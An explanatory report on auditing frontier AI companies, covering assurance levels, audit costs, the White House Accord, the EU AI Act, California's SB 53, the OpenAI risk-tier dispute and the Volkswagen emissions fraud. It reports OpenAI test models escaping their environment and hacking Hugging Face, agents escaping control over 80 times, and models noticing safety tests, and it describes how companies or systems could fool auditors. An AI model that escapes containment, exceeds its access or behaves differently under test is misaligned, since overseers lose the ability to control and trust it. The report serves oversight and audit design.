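Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves:

| Level | Typical length | Evidence the auditor needs | What the audit can still miss |
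|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the workings of key models; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
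| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; attested hardware; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Suppose a developer claims that it tested every model for cyberattack skills before release. An AAL-1 auditor can run separate tests on one model for three weeks and report that it found nothing alarming, but it relies largely on the company's word about whether the company ran its own tests.

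At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests to check the reported results. The auditor also reads the release checklists, asks staff how they make decisions in practice, and confirms that the model being audited is the one customers use. These checks should catch a company that was careless or reported only its favourable results.

An AAL-2 auditor still works from samples. If a company skipped the test for two of its last 40 releases and the auditor examines ten at random, the chance of missing both is (30 × 29)/(40 × 39), or about 56%. If the company chooses the ten, it can leave out both.

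An AAL-3 auditor follows major training runs and releases as they happen, so the auditor doesn't have to reconstruct decisions afterwards. Records of computing use should reveal any large run the company didn't mention. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company is actively trying to cheat and has ample resources. They take some chips apart to look for tampering, and other specialists attack the verification system. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for agreements such as one between the United States and China. It would depend on the technical checks of training and deployment described earlier, most of which aren't ready.

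In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even at a company that met these recommendations, auditors would be better at finding mistakes than at finding lies.

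### Security and cost

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before letting auditors in. Anyone who steals the model weights can run the model without its safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. An auditor who works for several competitors could carry information from one to another, even by accident. Privacy law and export controls also restrict who may see some of the material.

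Companies planning a merger, for instance, deal with this by letting a separate team study confidential records in an isolated system and keeping that team out of decisions where the knowledge would give an unfair advantage. An AI auditor could similarly work on a monitored computer on the developer's premises. The isolation has to protect the auditor too, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its model to pass them. The UK AI Security Institute's confidential evaluations with Anthropic protected both sides this way, but covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

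Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. The largest developers can easily afford this, though the estimates may not include the time their own engineers would spend answering questions. A small developer might not be able to afford even AAL-1. For large companies, security is probably the more serious objection, and it grows with each level because the evidence auditors need to detect deception is also the most valuable to a thief.

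### The rules in December 2026

Three sets of rules bear on what the leading developers must let others check. None requires a particular assurance level.

| | White House Accord | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the checker | The company | The European Commission | Nobody, as the law doesn't require an audit |
| What the checker may inspect | The company's safety controls, to an undefined depth | Documents, the model and its source code | Nothing routinely, but the attorney general can issue subpoenas |
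| What becomes public | Apparently nothing, unless the company chooses | No general duty to publish an evaluation | The company's safety framework and a report on each new model |
| What follows a false statement | No penalty under the Accord | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four layers of control. Each company has to monitor its models, have an internal team make sure the monitoring works, and "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether it works. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

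The Accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committee meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies face no penalty for missing that deadline.

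The Accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have its controls assessed by the firm that designed them, or agree on an audit scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the criticism follows from the Accord's own terms. Vagueness was also a problem in companies' earlier voluntary commitments to the White House. After studying whether companies had kept them, Wang (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, recommended addressing the underspecified ones.

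Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies. Companies would disclose their financial ties to auditors and use standard contracts, so that they couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before starting their new job. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. A separate body would accredit auditors and could withdraw the accreditation.

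In the European Union, the European Commission, rather than the developer, can choose who checks a model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 91, it can demand documents. If these don't establish whether the company complies, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. The fine in the table applies to misleading answers and refusals to give access as well as breaches of the main rules. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million for misleading the Commission. However, the Act doesn't oblige the Commission to inspect every developer regularly.

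California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state. The law forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for violations. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said of the developers, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A vague framework therefore makes it harder to catch a company breaking it.

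The law also has a gap before release. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. A month later, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which may leave a similar gap.

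### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document the law requires, in May. Under that framework, the company would assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that an AI system escapes human control. Forlini reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

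OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its work on serious risks. It said the newer document explains how those practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". On this view, OpenAI did the safety work under the older framework and only described it differently in the newer document. The Midas Project replied that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, so OpenAI had no work under it in that category to describe.

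The Midas Project seems to be right about what OpenAI published, since the tiers are visibly missing from the public documents. But those documents don't show whether OpenAI assessed loss of control and assigned tiers internally. An AAL-2 auditor could ask for the assessments, check that their dates precede the releases, and interview the people who wrote them. If the assessments exist, only the narrower legal question of whether OpenAI had to publish them would remain.

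California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over a wider set of safety statements. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, while failing to follow its own policies. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company discovered the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

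The court has yet to rule on these allegations. But if the figure of 80 is right, this case, like the lawsuit over Google's account settings, shows how much an official with legal powers can learn that an outside tester can't. Even those powers have limits. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An auditor who met similar resistance would have no subpoena but could refuse to give a favourable opinion, as Brundage and colleagues recommend when a company withholds access without a good reason.

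### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

An auditor with full access to a test may still reach the wrong conclusion, because the tested party can behave differently when it knows about the test, as Volkswagen did for years with its diesel cars.

American regulators tested cars' emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stayed still, using a published sequence of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them in ordinary driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

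Researchers at West Virginia University were not looking for fraud when they found that two Volkswagen diesels passed emissions tests on laboratory rollers but far exceeded the legal limit on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on public roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit, which suggests that neither the equipment nor road driving in general caused the high readings.

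Repeating the laboratory test would not have helped, even without notice, because the software would have detected the rollers each time. The road measurements worked because the software treated the conditions as ordinary driving.

The road tests did not show why the emissions were high. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. Californian regulators then retested the cars and still found excessive emissions. The company admitted the deception to the regulators in September 2015, more than a year after the road results came out.

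Any scheduled audit of an AI developer could miss how its systems normally run. A company could turn on a filter for the three weeks of an AAL-1 audit, or give the auditor a more cautious version of the model than its customers get. The model can add to the problem, as AI models now sometimes say during safety tests that they think they are being tested.

### Checks that a company can't prepare for

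Unannounced inspections help when a company doesn't have enough time to prepare after learning of them. A company can't move a thousand chips out of a building after an auditor arrives, but an engineer can switch on a filter in seconds. For software safeguards, the auditor therefore has to check past records, for example by picking 20 days at random from the previous year and requesting the filter's logs for those days. The logs prove little if the company could have edited them, so AAL-4 requires logs that reveal tampering.

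An auditor can check whether customers are using the audited system by opening ordinary accounts under names the developer doesn't know, sending the same prompts as in the official test, and comparing the answers. A consistent difference would show that the audited system wasn't the one in use, though the cause might be an innocent update. The prompts have to resemble normal requests, or the system could still detect the test. Real customers' conversations would provide the most realistic prompts, but auditors would need a way to use them without exposing what people wrote.

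Auditors can't use secret accounts to test models that only the company's employees can use, such as the two that attacked Hugging Face. For those, they need the company's own records or people willing to talk. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, an employee told Californian regulators in August 2015 that the cars controlled emissions differently on test rollers and on the road, despite supervisors' instructions not to reveal this.

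SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law, but it protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that a filter had been off for a month would have to rely on California's general law for employees who report suspected violations. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The EU's AI Act extends Europe's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

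Protection against dismissal alone may not persuade someone to risk a career and valuable company shares. Brundage and colleagues therefore include rewards at AAL-4 for people who disclose computing that the company hasn't accounted for. Rewards could attract false reports, so auditors would still need records to check those reports against.
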